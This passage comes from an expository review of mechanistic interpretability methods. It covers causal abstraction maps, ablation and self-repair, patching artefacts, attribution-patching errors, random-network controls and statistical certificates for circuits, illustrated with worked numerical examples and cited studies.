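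They suggest two main responses. Researchers could accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Those who want a single explanation could require it to meet several criteria, including a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit would not be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. One extra neuron also seems a poor reason to reject a mechanism.

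The first response is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict what the network does on familiar inputs. It works less well for someone repairing the network, because two explanations that predict the same result for every swap tried so far may imply changes to different neurons.

### Maps that do the algorithm's work

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The simplest map assigns each variable to certain neurons. A linear map also allows a variable to occupy a direction across many neurons. A non-linear map can be any reversible function φ. The researcher applies φ to the activations from two runs, swaps the part that is supposed to hold the variable, and applies φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations.

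Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that does the task. They assume mainly that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

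Suppose an addition network has nothing inside it that resembles a carry. The sums 27 + 45 and 21 + 45 still produce different activations, so φ can compute the carry for each sum from its activation and store it in a separate coordinate. If a researcher swaps the carry from the first sum into the second, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that the later layers turn into 76, as the carry hypothesis predicts. The experiment succeeds even though φ, rather than the network, computed the carry. Anderson's translation between pictures and propositions relied on the same freedom to do computation in the mapping.

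The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" with the right name, and the proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. When the models' weights were still random, a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of every size on held-out examples. These models could not do the task, so the map must have supplied much of what the algorithm needed.

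For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. But in another task, where a small network had to compare pairs of vectors, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map with too little capacity.

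The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. The components of a transformer layer begin by multiplying their input by a weight matrix, so they can read a direction immediately, while a variable that takes an eight-layer network to extract is much less accessible to them. Linear maps also passed the control with random weights in the name task. Allowing only linear maps still allows for a circle of digits, which can lie in a plane of the activation space that a linear map can isolate.

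Some empirical evidence also suggests that language models represent causal variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. This evidence is weak because most researchers have searched with linear maps. The same paper mentions small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. A linear map could miss a mechanism that uses such representations.

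Almost any algorithm can fit the network if the map is unlimited. Limiting the map prevents this, but it may exclude a correct algorithm, and more than one may still fit. The two XOR algorithms both achieved perfect scores with maps that simply assigned variables to groups of neurons.

### What happens when a component is missing

Ablation has a different problem, called self-repair. When researchers remove an important component, later components often seem to make up for some of the loss. In GPT-2 Small, for example, "backup" heads appear to take over when researchers remove the heads that normally supply the name in sentences like the one about the mango. If a network can compensate, a small drop in performance doesn't show that the removed component was unimportant.

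In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that the later component takes over when the first one is removed. They propose that it was already opposing the first, and that removing the first one ends that opposition.

Suppose a neuron adds 3 to a model's preference for the right answer, and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 1, leaving a preference of 2. Ablating the first neuron removes its 3, and the later neuron then subtracts nothing. The preference drops by only 2, so the ablation understates the first neuron's direct contribution. A researcher who sees the later neuron's contribution go from −1 to 0 may conclude that it was a backup compensating for the loss.

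Halving the signal can show whether the later neuron responds in proportion to it or switches only when it has nearly gone, which a single ablation can't. A proportional neuron would subtract 0.5, leaving a preference of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. A neuron that switches would still subtract 1, leaving 0.5.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the dose corresponding to any replacement value v is

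λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it halfway between its activations for the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. If a neuron is at 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −4. For a neuron at 1 and −1, setting it to zero is a dose of 0. Zero ablation can therefore remove the difference between the statements in one neuron, but reverse and exaggerate it in another.

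In each model, one or two neurons carried 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the dose to those neurons and measured 81 later neurons and directions. The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the dose; 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Straight lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with a typical error of 9% of each contribution's range.

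An alternative explanation is that the model rescales its activations before producing an output, so removing one component makes the others count for more. This rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the cases they checked. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that some apparent backups are counterweights. It is weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation, because three of the ten heads did not follow the rule. The researchers also chose the 81 neurons and directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and measured only one token on the main task. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to other tasks and that the fit does not exclude other smooth curves.

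Either way, the size of an ablation's effect is a poor guide to what a component normally contributes. It would be an even worse guide under true redundancy, because if either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing. The ablations of induction heads had the opposite problem. Their effect was too large, because some of the removed heads also had another function.

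### Activations a network never produces

Patching can put a network in a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose all the natural activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin. With enough such swaps, patching can produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

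Moving an activation outside its natural range may do no harm, for example if the next layer ignores the direction of the move. But it can also produce the right answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which three units add up to a score, and any positive score means class A. They then patched class B activations by adding the average difference between the classes.

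| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. That experiment shows that the network can produce A through unit 3, but it doesn't show that the network ever does so.

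As one control, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point between natural activations of class A. The score then returns to zero, and they conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural state. But the correction also removes the effect in the second case, which used an ordinary unit. The corrected point is the average of the two A activations, and the network never produces that average either. Checking whether normally silent units have become active is a more direct test here.

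Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention on real models produced unnatural activations. In each case, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This comparison is a useful control, although a large distance doesn't mean the conclusion drawn from the intervention is wrong. It would clearly suit Levy and Geva's edits to digits, which were greatly amplified.

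Researchers can also train the map to keep patched activations close to natural ones. In a small synthetic task, this reduced a measure of the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99% of swaps still produced the predicted output. Keeping the activations closer reduces the risk that the patched network uses an abnormal route, but does not remove it, because even a small change can activate a silent unit.

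### Estimates in place of patches

In large models, researchers often don't patch every component, because each patch needs another run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output. If M is the output score, a a component's activation and δ the change a patch would make, the true effect and its estimate are

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = slope of M at a × δ.

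The estimate is exact if M is a straight line. For example, if M(a) = a² instead and a patch changes a from 1 to 2, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. A second-order correction adds half the second derivative times δ², which is 1 here, and brings the estimate to 3.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with actual patching for 14 combinations of model and task. The average error over the five components with the largest true effects ran from 7.41% to 68.65% of the range of effects.

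Such errors can change which components researchers include in a circuit. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by actual patching on the name task but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. A researcher who used the estimates to choose 20 heads and patched only those would not have tested this head.

The correction moved this head up to 12th. It was less reliable elsewhere:

| Model and task | Estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
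|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

In the second row, one step made the estimate worse because δ was too large for the slope and curvature at the starting point to describe what happened further along, but splitting the change into five steps helped. In the last row, neither one step nor five helped much.

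Zhang and Wang also provide a warning score based on the size of the correction relative to the estimate. In Pythia 410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that were that wrong. The best control is still to patch the components directly, including a sample of those that the estimate ranks low. Even perfect estimates would only reproduce the patching results, including any ambiguity in them.

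### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that apparently responded to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that methods for explaining neural networks have similar problems. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and found that a probe could predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

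Random weights scramble the input without necessarily destroying the information in it. "Wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn which activations go with a good review. Interventions can also appear to support a proposed algorithm in a network with random weights. In the vector-comparison task that Sutter and colleagues used, their most complex map reached more than 80% agreement with the algorithm in such a network.

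The control is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a probe is right 70% of the time on random copies and 80% on the trained network, most of its improvement over guessing does not depend on training. When Méloux and colleagues made this kind of comparison for probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller. Researchers have extended the idea to statistical tests of circuits.

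Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. If an explanation does no better on the trained network than on random ones, its performance on the trained network doesn't support it. Even an explanation that does better could be one of many that fit the trained network equally well, as with XOR.

### Two repairs for the same mistake

Some language models wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.8. People reasonably suspect that the model treats the numbers as something other than decimals, such as Bible verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and the 11th of September comes after the 8th. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce reported that suppressing neurons linked to Bible verses and dates corrected the answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an older Meta model.

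This repair is suggestive, but an automated system labeled the neurons based on the texts that activate them most strongly. Such labels don't establish what the neurons do when the model compares decimals. The neurons might respond to any pair of numbers separated by a mark, in which case "Bible verses" would be too narrow a description.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports a different repair in the same model. The model was wrong every time when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", wrong 95% of the time in its normal chat format, and always right in a plainer format that ended with "Answer:". Sandoval corrected the answer in the question-and-answer format by inserting the output of the layer 10 attention heads from the plainer format. Inserting the output in the other direction produced the mistake, and the same repair failed at layers 9 and 11.

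The preprint has several inconsistencies. An appendix describes the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times at a setting where the model should always choose its most probable token. The repetitions therefore provide little more information than a single run and shouldn't produce a rate of 95%.

He also claims that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads can repair the answer, that seven can't, and that odd-numbered heads never help. But elsewhere in the paper, he shows each even-numbered head succeeding by itself. Testing every set of eight heads 50 times, as he describes, would take 643,500 trials, but he mentions 3,000 in the conclusion. The claim is also implausible on its face, since a layer adds its heads' outputs together and their numbering has no obvious connection with what they do. The transplant at layer 10 may well work, but the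 division between odd and even heads needs an independent test.

The results for other numbers are more informative about the cause. The text reports success on 80% of the pairs tested, which the detailed results contradict:

| Pair | Larger if the digits after the point are a whole number | Answer in the "Q:" and "A:" format | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.11 | Wrong | Worked |
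| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.85 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.25 | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.11 | Wrong | Failed |

The transplant worked on one of the two pairs that needed it. A model that always read the digits after the point as a whole number would have got all five wrong. Always reading the numbers as dates doesn't fit either, because 8.7 and 8.12, and 3.4 and 3.25, could be dates too. The cause may be more specific to 9.11 and 10.11, or several influences may have to combine before the answer changes.

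The rate of this mistake also varies between models. Sandoval reports error rates of 20% for the base Mistral 7B model and 60% for the base Llama 3.1 70B model. Training to follow instructions apparently reduced the rate from 80% to 5% in a small Gemma model but raised it from 95% to 100% in Llama 3.1 8B. He says he ran each model ten times, which can't give rates of 95% or 5%, so these figures are rough at best. If the differences are real, a repair that works in Llama may not explain the mistake in other models.

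Both repairs can work in the same model without either one locating the source of the error. Suppose the model's preference for 9.8 is the sum of three influences:

- +2 from comparing the numbers as decimals
- −1.5 from associations with verses and dates
- −1.5 from the format of the prompt.

The total is −1, so the model chooses 9.11. Removing the associations raises the total to +0.5, and so does removing the influence of the format. Strengthening the decimal comparison from 2 to 3.5 would have the same effect, although nothing was wrong with the comparison. Any intervention that adds more than 1 to the total will correct the answer, wherever it acts.

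The two repairs might also act on the same causal chain. The format could change what the heads at layer 10 attend to, and that change could activate the verse and date neurons in later layers. To test this, a researcher could perform the transplant and check whether those neurons become less active. If they do, restoring their earlier activations should bring the mistake back.

A third possibility is that the transplant carries the answer "9.8", or a general preference for the number with fewer digits. To test this, the researcher could take the layer 10 output from a plain prompt about 9.8 and 9.91, where the right answer is 9.91, and insert it into the failing prompt about 9.8 and 9.11. The model should then answer 9.8 if the output carries a better way of comparing decimals, or 9.91 if it carries the finished answer. For the neurons, the researcher could suppress them while the model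 compares 9.8 with 9.91. If the model now chooses 9.8, suppressing them has only given it a different bias.

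## Choosing behavioural and causal tests that tell rival mechanisms apart

When several mechanisms fit the same errors and the same swap results, a researcher has to choose the next experiment. She could run a behavioural test on a thousand new prompts, or a causal test that patches the network on fifty old ones. The two tests can be compared on one scale because both produce outputs, and each candidate mechanism makes those outputs more or less probable.

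### Evidence per trial

Each output multiplies the odds between mechanism M and a rival R by a likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so each trial adds some amount of evidence. If M is the true mechanism, the average amount is

K(M, R) = Σ P_M(y) × log[P_M(y) / P_R(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible output y and the logarithm is the natural one. Statisticians call this expected log-likelihood ratio the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when M and R give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise.

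The two mechanisms in the earlier example make errors on 30% and 20% of prompts. If the first is at work, each prompt adds an average of 0.3 × log 1.5 + 0.7 × log 0.875 = 0.028 to the log odds in its favour. Odds of 20:1 correspond to log 20, or about 3, so reaching them takes a little over 100 prompts. If, after a certain swap, the first mechanism gives a particular answer 90% of the time and the second gives it 10% of the time, each swap adds an average of 1.76. That is as much as about 60 prompts add, so two swaps will usually be enough.

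The ratio becomes infinite if the network gives an output that is impossible under R. Real networks occasionally give stray answers, so a researcher should assign every mechanism a small probability of giving any output. Otherwise one stray answer could eliminate the right mechanism.

### The distance to the nearest rival

A researcher usually wants to exclude many rivals at once, including some very similar to her preferred mechanism. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a claim, such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer", and considers every mechanism that would make it false. It defines a certificate as a rule for deciding when to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the rule must have at most probability α of ever asserting it.

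Suppose the researcher can run several tests and gives a share w of her trials to each. The evidence per trial against a rival R is then the weighted sum of the K values for the separate tests. The distance D* is

D* = max over w of [min over R of Σ w × K(M, R)]

where R ranges over the mechanisms that make the claim false. In words, she divides her trials in the way that gives the most evidence against whichever rival is hardest to exclude.

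For example, suppose test A yields evidence of 0.02 per trial against the first rival and none against the second, while test B yields none against the first and 0.06 per trial against the second. Using only test B would yield no evidence against the first rival. If three quarters of the trials go to test A, the weaker test, evidence against each rival accumulates at 0.015 per trial. Any other division lowers the rate for one of them, so D* is 0.015.

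He and colleagues prove that if D* is zero, no number of trials will help. If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is 3.0/0.01, or about 300. They also prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as α becomes very small. At ordinary levels of α the cost is higher. Their certificates for circuits took between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum, which would turn 300 trials into something between 1,000 and 5,700.

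One of their certificates uses the ratio of how well a broad mixture of mechanisms predicted the data to how well the best-fitting mechanism for which the claim is false did. The researcher can assert the claim when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. She can check after every trial because, if the claim is false, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. But the guarantee doesn't cover rival mechanisms missing from the set she started with.

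### Two networks with the same output

To show that D* can be exactly zero, He and colleagues built two networks of units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, each of four units should turn on if an odd number of the other three are on, and the units get this right between 78% and 85% of the time. The other network is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, and each copy is correct 69.7% of the time.

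An experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain. In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578. In the recurrent network, the starting states of the other units each affect the output twice and cancel out. The probability of a match is also 0.578 there, because He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability to make the two equal. These inputs and outputs therefore provide no evidence about which network produced them.

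Recording one internal unit distinguishes the two equally supported mechanisms. Suppose the experimenter reads unit 2 after one step, using a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. If the network is the recurrent one, the odds that it is recurrent reach 20:1 after about 17 trials on average.

Most of this evidence comes from half of the trials. When units 3 and 4 start in the same state, both networks predict that unit 2 will probably match unit 1, so reaching 20:1 odds would take about 190 such trials. When units 3 and 4 start in different states, the recurrent network makes the opposite prediction from the chain, and about nine such trials are enough. The experimenter could have halved the number of trials by always starting units 3 and 4 in different states.

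The networks are equivalent only at this delay, so reading the output at another time can also tell them apart. He and colleagues prove that, for any one delay, every recurrent network has an equivalent network without feedback, but the two need not match at the next delay.

Access to a network's internal units can also fail to help. If the experimenter records only three units of the recurrent network after one step, even repeated recordings contain no information about how reliable the fourth unit is, because its errors have not yet reached the others. Waiting another step, or setting the fourth unit directly, can reveal this.

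### Certified circuits

The same theory applies to circuits in trained networks. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers ran each network on two beginnings of a sequence, copied the activations of some hidden units from one run into the other, and continued with the same ending. If those units carry the parity, the network should answer as if it had read the beginning from which the activations were copied.

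The smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in one. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't determine the size of the circuit.

They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. The original model needed three attention heads, while each of five retrained versions needed two. But these counts depend on the threshold set for the share of prompts on which the heads must work. In one of the five, the best pair of heads worked on 90.5% of prompts, so a threshold of 91% would have raised its count to three.

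The researchers then tested seven open language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each task, they searched for small sets of heads and estimated the success rates in a pilot. Before the main test, they recorded their claims and how many interventions they expected each one to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

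The success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the registered claims were only those that the pilot had suggested were true. The forecasts of how many interventions a test would need are more useful, because they let researchers use a pilot to judge whether an experiment is feasible. The number needed depends mainly on how far the success rate is from the threshold. In one of the recurrent networks, the median was about 1,300 interventions for a gap of 4 percentage points, 5,800 for 2 points, and 22,500 for 1 point.

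The wording of a claim also affects how much testing it needs. A researcher can show that some pair of heads is enough by finding one such pair, but showing that no pair is enough means ruling out every pair, which took between about 113,000 and 331,000 interventions per model.

Researchers more often measure a circuit's success rate on one batch of prompts and report whether it passes the threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method wrongly accepted the circuit 38% of the time with batches of 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted no such false claims in 3,600 tests.

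Sampling error alone can explain this. A set of heads that really works on 89.5% of prompts will score above 90% on about 39% of random batches of 100. The 38% overstates the practical harm, because a circuit that works 89.5% of the time is about as useful as one that works 90%. But 38% is a serious error rate for a paper that reports the exact size of a circuit.

Even a correctly certified size reveals little about the algorithm. If two hidden units carry the parity, the network might update it one digit at a time or look up the parity of several digits together. In GPT-2, the swapped heads might carry a name, its position in the sentence or an instruction to suppress the other name. Any of these could make the model choose the name from the other prompt. A difference in size also does not imply a difference in algorithm, since one network may store in three units what another stores in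 two.

### A procedure for choosing tests

To learn about the algorithm, a researcher needs tests on which the algorithms themselves disagree. She can look for them in six steps:

1. List the rival mechanisms, including mixtures of them.
2. Work out the errors each one would make and its output after a swap.
3. Choose the inputs on which these predictions differ most.
4. Fix the predictions and the controls before running the test.
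5. Intervene.
6. Use the surviving mechanism to predict errors that nobody has looked for yet.

Suppose a small transformer reads four digits and correctly reports the largest about 90% of the time. It might use a running maximum, which compares each new digit with the largest so far. It might instead use a tournament, which compares the first digit with the second and the third with the fourth, then compares the two winners. Or it might use the running maximum on some lists and the tournament on others.

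The researcher derives the errors by assuming that every comparison picks the smaller digit 5% of the time. In a running maximum, a largest digit in first place must win three comparisons, so the network misses it with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. A largest digit in last place must win only one. In the tournament, the largest digit must win two comparisons wherever it appears.

| Position of the largest digit | Errors, running maximum | Errors, tournament |
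|---|---|---|
| First or second | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| Third | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Last | 5.0% | 9.8% |

If the largest digit is equally likely to be in any position, the overall error rates are 10.8% and 9.8%. If the network uses a running maximum, reaching 20:1 odds from the overall rate alone would take about 4,800 lists. Also recording the position of the largest digit reduces this to about 330, and using only lists with the largest digit last reduces it to about 195. But the researcher should keep some of the other lists, because a network that favours the last digit would also do well on those 195.

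For the intervention, she runs the network on 5, 4, 3, 6 and replaces the activations at the third digit, in every layer, with those from a run on 9, 2, 7, 1. If the network keeps a running maximum, the third position supplies 9, the largest of the first three digits in the second list, so the answer should be 9. If it uses a tournament, the third position supplies only the digit 7, so the answer should be 7. If the swap has no effect, the answer will be 6.

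Comparisons still fail 5% of the time, and she might assume that 1% of answers are stray, spread evenly over the ten digits. The running maximum then gives 9 about 85% of the time and the tournament about 0.1%. A single 9 therefore favours the running maximum by about 850 to 1.

A mixture is harder to exclude, because a network that used the running maximum on 80% of lists would still answer 9 after most swaps. The expected evidence for a pure running maximum over this mixture is roughly 0.1 per swap, so certifying that the network uses a running maximum on more than 80% of lists would take at least about 30 swaps. Nobody could certify that it always does, because the rival mixtures include ones that use it on any share of lists below 100%, however close, which makes D* zero for that claim.

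She also needs controls. If the activations come from a run on 1, 2, 8, 3, both mechanisms predict the answer 8, because 8 is both the third digit and the largest so far. If the network doesn't answer 8, the swap has probably missed whatever the network uses, and the main result would mean little. If the activations come from a run on 4, 5, 3, 7, neither mechanism predicts a change, so a change would suggest that the swap is disturbing something else. She should decide in advance which layers to patch, how many swaps to run and which results would count against each mechanism, because otherwise she could keep trying patches until one produced a 9.

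If the running maximum passes, the researcher can then examine errors on a list such as 9, 3, 1, 2. A running maximum compares the 9 with the 3, then the 1, then the 2. If the 9 loses to the 3, the final answer is usually 3, and if it loses later, the answer is usually 2. The network should therefore answer 2 about 9.5% of the time and 3 about 4.5% of the time. A tournament would give each answer about 4.8% of the time.

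If the two errors are equally common, either the running-maximum explanation is doubtful despite the swaps, or the assumption that all comparisons are equally reliable is wrong. For instance, close pairs of digits might be harder to compare. The researcher would have to revise the explanation or the assumption and derive new predictions.

### Matching outputs and then patching

Zhang and Ma (2026) worked in a similar order in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*. They asked whether one network changes its method to suit the prompt, which they call algorithm routing. They trained transformers on regression prompts with several kinds of data, each suited to a different method. Ridge regression suits data in which many inputs matter a little, and lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero, suits data in which only a few inputs matter. Huber regression limits the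 influence of outliers, and a nearest-neighbour method relies on the most similar examples.

The first test, a behavioural one, compared the network's answer to each prompt with the answers of all four methods and identified the closest. In a network with 306 million parameters, the closest method was the best-suited one on 82% of prompts. The figure was 94% on the quarter of prompts where one method was most clearly closest, and 63% on the quarter where the choice was least clear.

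One of the four methods always comes out closest in the comparison, even if the network uses none of them. As with the simpler regressions, an answer close to ridge regression's doesn't show which steps produced it.

Zhang and Ma also considered mixtures of methods. If two methods are each unbiased on the data that suits them and off by Δ on the data that suits the other, an equal blend is off by Δ/2 on both kinds of data. This adds Δ²/4 to the average squared error, and no other fixed blend does better. A blend that changes with the prompt can avoid this error, so they trained one, along with a system that picks one method per prompt. Both matched the best-suited method less closely than the network did.

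This makes a fixed blend unlikely, but not a changing one. In the experiment, one changing blend, trained separately, performed worse than the network, but the network could contain a better blend. In a smaller network, the behaviour also shifted smoothly from one method toward another as the data changed, as it would if the network used a blend.

For the intervention, they paired prompts suited to different methods. At the layer where a probe could best read which method suited the prompt, they replaced only the part of the activation that carried this information with the same part from the other prompt. If the patch changes the network's method, the closest match should become the method suited to the other prompt.

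| Source of the patch | Switched to the intended method | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt suited to that method | 73.8% | 0.012 |
| Prompt suited to a different, unintended method | 24.5% | 0.037 |
| Random prompt | 18.7% | 0.031 |
| Prompt suited to the same method as before | 13.2% | 0.008 |

The controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. The small loss of accuracy, which Zhang and Ma count as another strength, is hard to reconcile with a real change of method. When only a few inputs matter, lasso regression has an error of 0.149 and ridge regression has an error of 0.375, on the scale used in the table. A patch that made the network use the wrong method on most prompts should have increased its error by much more than 0.012.

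In many of the switches, the answer may have moved only slightly, from just nearer one method's answer to just nearer another's. But switches were even more common, at 85.9%, on the prompts where one method had been most clearly closest, and small movements can't easily explain those. Reporting how far each answer moved toward the new method's answer would help settle this. Zhang and Ma conclude that the patched directions affect which method the output resembles, but they don't claim that the network contains a discrete switch.

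### New errors from an ablation

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), by Yair Lakretz and other researchers, worked in the other direction, from the inside of a network to its errors. The network was an LSTM, an older type that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The researchers disabled each of its 1,300 units in turn and tested whether the network could still match a verb to a distant subject, as in "The boy near the cars smiles".

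Removing one unit lowered the network's accuracy toward chance when the subject was singular, and removing another did the same for plural subjects. No other unit had a comparable effect. Other units tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, but they updated at each new noun, so they could help only if no other noun came between the subject and the verb.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues worked out what errors such a network should make. In "The boys that the father under the trees watches know the farmers", "know" has to match "boys" and "watches" has to match "father". If the two long-range units hold the number of "boys", they can't also hold the number of "father". As the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) explains, the network then has to rely on its other units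 for "watches", and the nearer noun, "trees", pushes them towards the plural.

The network should therefore get "know" right and "watches" wrong. This prediction is a good test because "know" is further from its subject, so it would be the harder verb if the network's memory just faded with distance.

Lakretz and colleagues found the same kind of sparse mechanism in an Italian network and confirmed the prediction there. The network's accuracy on inner verbs of this kind fell below chance. A network that had lost the subject's number would score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that this one tended to make the verb agree with the wrong noun.

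Lakretz and colleagues then gave similar sentences to Italian speakers, who also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one but stayed above chance. This result makes the hypothesis they drew from the network worth pursuing in people. It isn't strong evidence that people rely on a few specialised cells, because a general strain on memory in the middle of a nested sentence could produce the same pattern.

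### Double dissociation

The two ablations in the LSTM form what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which one injury damages ability A but not B, and another damages B but not A. This is better evidence of separate parts than either injury alone. If removing a component lowers a network's accuracy on multiplication from 90% to 50% but on addition only from 99% to 97%, both tasks might depend on the same part, with multiplication needing more of it. If removing another component damages addition and spares multiplication, multiplication's greater need for a shared part no longer explains the results by itself.

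A double dissociation doesn't show that the two abilities use different algorithms. Suppose an agreement mechanism subtracts a plural unit's activation from a singular unit's, and produces a singular verb if the result is positive and a plural verb if it is negative.

| Subject | Intact | Singular unit removed | Plural unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 1 − 0 = 1, correct | 0, guess | 1, correct |
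| Plural | 0 − 1 = −1, correct | −1, correct | 0, guess |

This system shows the same pattern as the LSTM, but it has only one mechanism, with a two-part memory. It would be wrong to conclude that it uses one procedure for singular subjects and another for plural subjects.

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations came close to a double dissociation in larger models. Few-shot learning depended more on function-vector heads, while the improvement in prediction over a long text depended more on induction heads. This pattern doesn't show what those heads compute.

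The usual faults of ablation can also hide or create damage on one side of the pattern. With 1,300 units and enough tasks, some pairs of units will look dissociated by chance, so a researcher should confirm the pattern on new examples.

### How much weight to give behaviour

Researchers disagree about what behavioural evidence can contribute once they can inspect a network's internals. On one view, errors suggest hypotheses and only interventions test them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call the division between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best, though they see its appeal, since many algorithms can produce the same outputs. Researchers use behaviour to identify what needs explaining, and it continues to limit which mechanisms are plausible. Williams and colleagues recommend careful studies of edge cases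 and patterns of breakdown instead of a single score for success on a task. They also point out that patching and ablation are partly behavioural, because researchers judge an intervention by its effect on the output.

Ku and colleagues, who infer algorithms from systematic errors, are closer to this second view, but they require direct manipulation before anyone claims that a pattern inside the network causes the behaviour. In their earlier paper on levels of analysis, He, Achterberg and colleagues describe how an account of what a system does narrows the search for its algorithm, and how knowledge of its parts limits which algorithms it could run.

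How much evidence a behavioural trial provides depends on the mechanisms being compared and the inputs used. Behaviour cannot distinguish Bayesian from ridge regression when their formulas are identical, or the recurrent network from the chain at a delay of two steps. When the largest digit comes last, the evidence for choosing between the running maximum and the tournament is about 0.015 per list. In the LSTM, a few well-chosen sentences would distinguish an overloaded memory from a fading one, but the researchers needed the ablations to know which sentences to choose.

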